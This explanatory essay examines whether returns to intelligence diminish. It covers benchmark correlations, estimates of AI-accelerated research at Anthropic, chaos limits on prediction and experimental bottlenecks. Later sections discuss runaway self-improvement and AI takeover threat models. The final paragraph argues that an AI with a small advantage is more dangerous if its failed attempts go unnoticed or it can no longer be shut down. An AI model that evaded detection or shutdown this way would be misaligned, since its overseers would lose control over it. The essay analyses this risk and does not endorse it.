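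On a very long test with ten questions for every unit of difficulty, a person who gains one unit of ability will answer ten more questions correctly on average, however able they were to begin with. This is because their chance of answering each question correctly is now what it used to be for a question one unit easier. If harder questions are rarer or less valuable, so that each unit of difficulty is worth half as much as the one below, each gain in ability is worth half as much as the last, and DragonGod's conclusion holds. If the hardest questions are the most valuable, returns could grow instead.

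We can't tell from item response theory which of these describes the world. JBlack's remark that most things are hard to predict suggests that there are many unsolved questions, but some of them may be unsolvable. Suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times, then make a second coin whose chance of heads equals the percentage of heads we got. Someone who knows that percentage and reasons perfectly will still call the second coin correctly only about 54% of the time on average. For questions like this, the curve flattens well below 100%.

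Whether questions are evenly spread also depends on the units used to measure ability. Lewis points out that in such models, the curve the modeller assumes determines which steps of ability count as equal, and that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits AI test scores about as well as the S-shape. A different curve would space the same questions differently. To learn how fast returns diminish, a researcher would need to know both how many questions each gain in ability solves and what resources it takes.

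### Whether AI models improve at everything together

Research on AI models now provides some of the evidence DragonGod asked for that ability generalises. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to place the models on a single scale of general capability. A single scale is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

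Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 15 benchmarks ranked models, with at least five models in common between each pair of benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

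Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a leaderboard from July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitated paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools, so they are closer than an exam to what DragonGod meant by real-world capability. The main analysis used 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Zhu then hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven, which explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, so the models' abilities were closely related but not identical. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, which probably made the prediction easier.

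Other studies found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its data and Zhu's came from the same company's leaderboard. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared ability in each of 56 subjects with a general ability estimated from all of them. The two nearly matched in most subjects but differed substantially in a smaller group.

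These numbers partly reflect the passage of time. Newer AI models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so their scores rise together, just as shoe size and vocabulary do among children of mixed ages although neither causes the other. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true effect could be anywhere from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from the same period. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among those released from September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived, the figure was 64%. The later group had only four models, so the fall may be due to chance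 in which models it included.

The evidence is mixed on forecasting, the skill closest to the insurer's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that models' success at predicting how business ventures would fare was most closely related to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning in many fields, and less closely to their scores on tests of factual knowledge and programming. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that forecasting ability varied greatly with the kind of question, and that giving models recent news improved their accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. This variation supports DragonGod's doubt that skill carries over automatically, even between forecasting topics.

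Correlations also don't show why models improve at many things together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores.

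The essay offers some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI does not consider it strong. The general component accounted for about half of the variation. The next largest component distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fitted this description were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the resulting skill had apparently not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers have not trained them for.

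The difference matters for the reply about new bets. In a deep world, an insurer that became better at predicting fires would also become better at predicting floods and bankruptcies without extra effort. In a contingent world, it could still learn to predict all three, but it would have to work on each separately.

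## Whether intelligence can build on itself, and what thinking cannot replace

People are slow at improving an AI's skills one at a time, but an AI might do the work itself. Some people expect this cognitive reinvestment to become a runaway process, in which each AI designs a smarter successor until one is superintelligent. DragonGod suspected in 2022 that the returns would diminish too sharply for this to be easy, and the follow-up calls the opposite expectation "a bit baffling/absurd honestly".

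### Evolution as evidence

The follow-up's main argument is that, because humans dominate the planet almost entirely through intelligence, natural selection should have kept raising it until the drawbacks of any further gain outweighed the benefits. DragonGod says intelligence was held back by the energy brains consume, the size of the birth canal, and the need to build on an existing brain in small steps.

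The list undermines the argument, because a computer faces none of these constraints. Some commenters also doubted that evolution had reached the biological optimum. Humans have had language for perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 years, which is not long to reorganise a brain. People also still differ widely in intelligence, which suggests that selection for it has been weak. One commenter thought present-day humans might be about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation, since they built one almost as soon as the cleverest of them could. These replies make it unlikely that human intelligence is a natural limit, but they do not show how much effort it takes to go beyond it.

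Another commenter argued that returns must be at least linear, because two robots can do twice as much thinking as one. DragonGod replied that Garry Kasparov had beaten "the world team" at chess when tens of thousands of people voted on the moves against him. The commenter agreed that doubling the budget would buy two robots with an IQ of 150, but probably not one with an IQ of 300.

DragonGod asked how much cognitive ability a developer gains from more computing resources. Running more copies of an AI is easy, but getting a better one requires more training computation or better software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as depending on training computation multiplied by software efficiency, so a discovery that doubles efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the computation would. This also affects whether there is a hardware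 overhang. Even if today's computers are too few for a superintelligence, as DragonGod suspected, they might be enough once the software improves.

### Harder ideas, faster researchers

Nobody in these discussions worked out how sharply returns must diminish to prevent runaway self-improvement. Researchers who model the problem use a number called r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles.

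Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. At r = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software twice as efficient two times over, so a single doubling of efficiency requires the total to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the same computers can now run twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes only 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. In general,

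time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fourth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 4.2 months |

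In every row, each improvement takes more work than the last. So DragonGod could be right that returns diminish, and progress could still accelerate if r is above 1. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought estimated r at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes both runaway progress and a slowdown.

The formula cannot hold forever. At r = 2 it fits infinitely many doublings into less than three and a half years, so r must fall at some point as the software approaches the best the hardware can run. The formula also assumes that research needs only thinking, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the supply of experiments is fixed, the pace of research rises with the square root of the labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers then makes research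 only 1.41 times as fast, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software would reduce the computing power that some experiments need, which brings the threshold back down towards 1.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

DragonGod was writing before AI did much AI research. By November 2026, AI was doing enough of it that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could estimate the effect inside a leading company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation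 did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

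Even an exact figure for the speed-up would not give r, which compares progress with the effort behind it. If the pace doubled, returns would look much better if research effort had tripled than if it had risen tenfold. Cotra tries to estimate that effort. To double overall progress through software alone, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, which under the square-root model requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the present figure to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. But that adjustment assumes diminishing returns, so using the result to calculate r would be circular.

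More direct measures of effort disagree. Anthropic's staff informally reported that its internal models made them about 12 times as productive, though one LessWrong commenter observed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it speeds up and overlook the rest. The company also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, and calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Because these estimates range from roughly a doubling to a twelvefold rise, r remains very uncertain.

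A speed-up can also be temporary. If a company adopts a tool that makes its researchers ten times as productive but never improves, progress jumps and then slows, because the remaining ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows no faster than before. For the first year or so, this might look just like the start of runaway progress. Some accelerations also have nothing to do with AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length.

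Two researchers at METR wrote in July 2026 that an acceleration in AI progress could fizzle out for lack of data, computation or experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. DragonGod's suspicion may therefore be right, but it is a poor reason to be confident that AI will improve slowly.

### Twelve bounces

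However quickly AI improves, some things will remain unpredictable. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, derives a limit on prediction from physics. He considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as the ball crosses to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = 5, so

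error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error.

An error in the ball's position the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. By then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better equipment cannot extend the prediction much further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

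Long before reaching that limit, a player gains little from better measurement. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four more, since 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125. More intelligence might help to design the camera, but it cannot make up for digits the camera didn't record.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so they rarely need to know where a chaotic series of bounces will end. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius.

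In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the same argument against the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. Commenters replied that a mind can be far more capable than humans without being omniscient, and that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but denies that this would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. The replies are right that an agent can often control an outcome without predicting everything that affects it. A farmer can dig an irrigation ditch without knowing when it will next rain, and a driver can steer through gusts of wind by correcting after each one. Chaos does rule out plans that must be set in full detail long in advance and that fail if any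 guess is wrong.

### Waiting for results

Many questions that are not chaotic still require observation or experiment. Mathematics is the main exception. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He had spent years of Sundays finding those factors, but anyone could check them by hand in minutes. An AI can make and test thousands of such guesses entirely on a computer. But a doctor who wants to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years has to wait at least five years, however clever the chemist who designed it.

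METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Some sceptics accept that AI could automate AI research but doubt that a data centre full of geniuses, largely cut off from the economy, could cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

The time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and four months of experiments. If an AI thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 months instead of ten. Even if its thinking takes no time, the experiments still take four months, so faster thinking alone can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. Better thinking can also save time by making some experiments unnecessary, much as Yudkowsky's imagined physicists learned a great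 deal from each frame. The number of experiments it could replace varies by field and is unknown for most fields.

Institutions also cause delays. A regulator has to read the trial results, and a company that learns of a flaw in its software has to write a fix, test it and persuade customers to install it. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw does not have to wait for regulators or customers, so slow institutions may hold back the benefits of AI more than its dangers.

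### How much of a lead is dangerous

A superintelligence that had to obey physics and wait for experiments might still be able to overpower humanity. AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball essay, sorts skills by how much room they leave to outperform humans. Almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, the best human chess players are far from perfect, and nobody can predict pinball very well. The danger depends partly on whether skills such as strategy and persuasion are more like chess than like noughts and crosses or pinball.

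In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right about forecasting and persuasion, an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still have no easy way to gain power over people.

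In a post asking why people think humans are stupid, DragonGod gave a different reason for doubting that a superintelligence would far surpass humans. DragonGod argued that humans are universal learners, who can understand anything that can be understood if they have enough time, and paper or a computer to extend their memory. Chimpanzees cannot, so on this view the jump from chimpanzee to human could happen only once.

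Commenters replied that people can lose to an opponent whose ideas they could eventually have understood. One imagined a medieval lord facing someone who is making gunpowder. The opponent's lead is not very large, but the lord has "absolutely no idea what's going on". The commenter admitted that the example is more about knowledge than intelligence. The example is also partly reassuring, because real lords learned about gunpowder and bought cannons, but a lord would have to survive the first attack to learn from it.

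Another commenter asked how anyone could have predicted that a slight advantage in language would let humans dominate the other apes, and why much greater speed or memory might not matter as much. DragonGod conceded that the ability to think about many things at once might be a "qualitatively huge" advantage, and that a mind with this ability might quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but doubted that it could solve any that humans never would. That doubt hardly affects how dangerous such a mind would be, because people cannot use a defence that they won't think of for another 200 years.

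Yudkowsky has mocked this sort of scepticism in a story about Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who thinks he is a top player and cannot accept that anyone could be far better. One reader complained that hardly anyone influential reasons like Mr. Humman, and that serious critics argue about questions such as how fast AI-assisted research will go. The complaint is fair, but the story is still a valid reply to anyone who thinks that being clever by local standards puts them close to the limit.

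The value of a small advantage also depends on how many chances each side gets. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of beating humans in each of a series of independent contests. Over 1,001 contests, such as trades in a market, it has more than a 99.9% chance of winning the majority. If a single defeat would eliminate it, its chance of surviving even ten contests is about 0.25%. An AI with a small advantage would therefore be much more dangerous if people didn't notice its failed attempts or could no longer shut it down.
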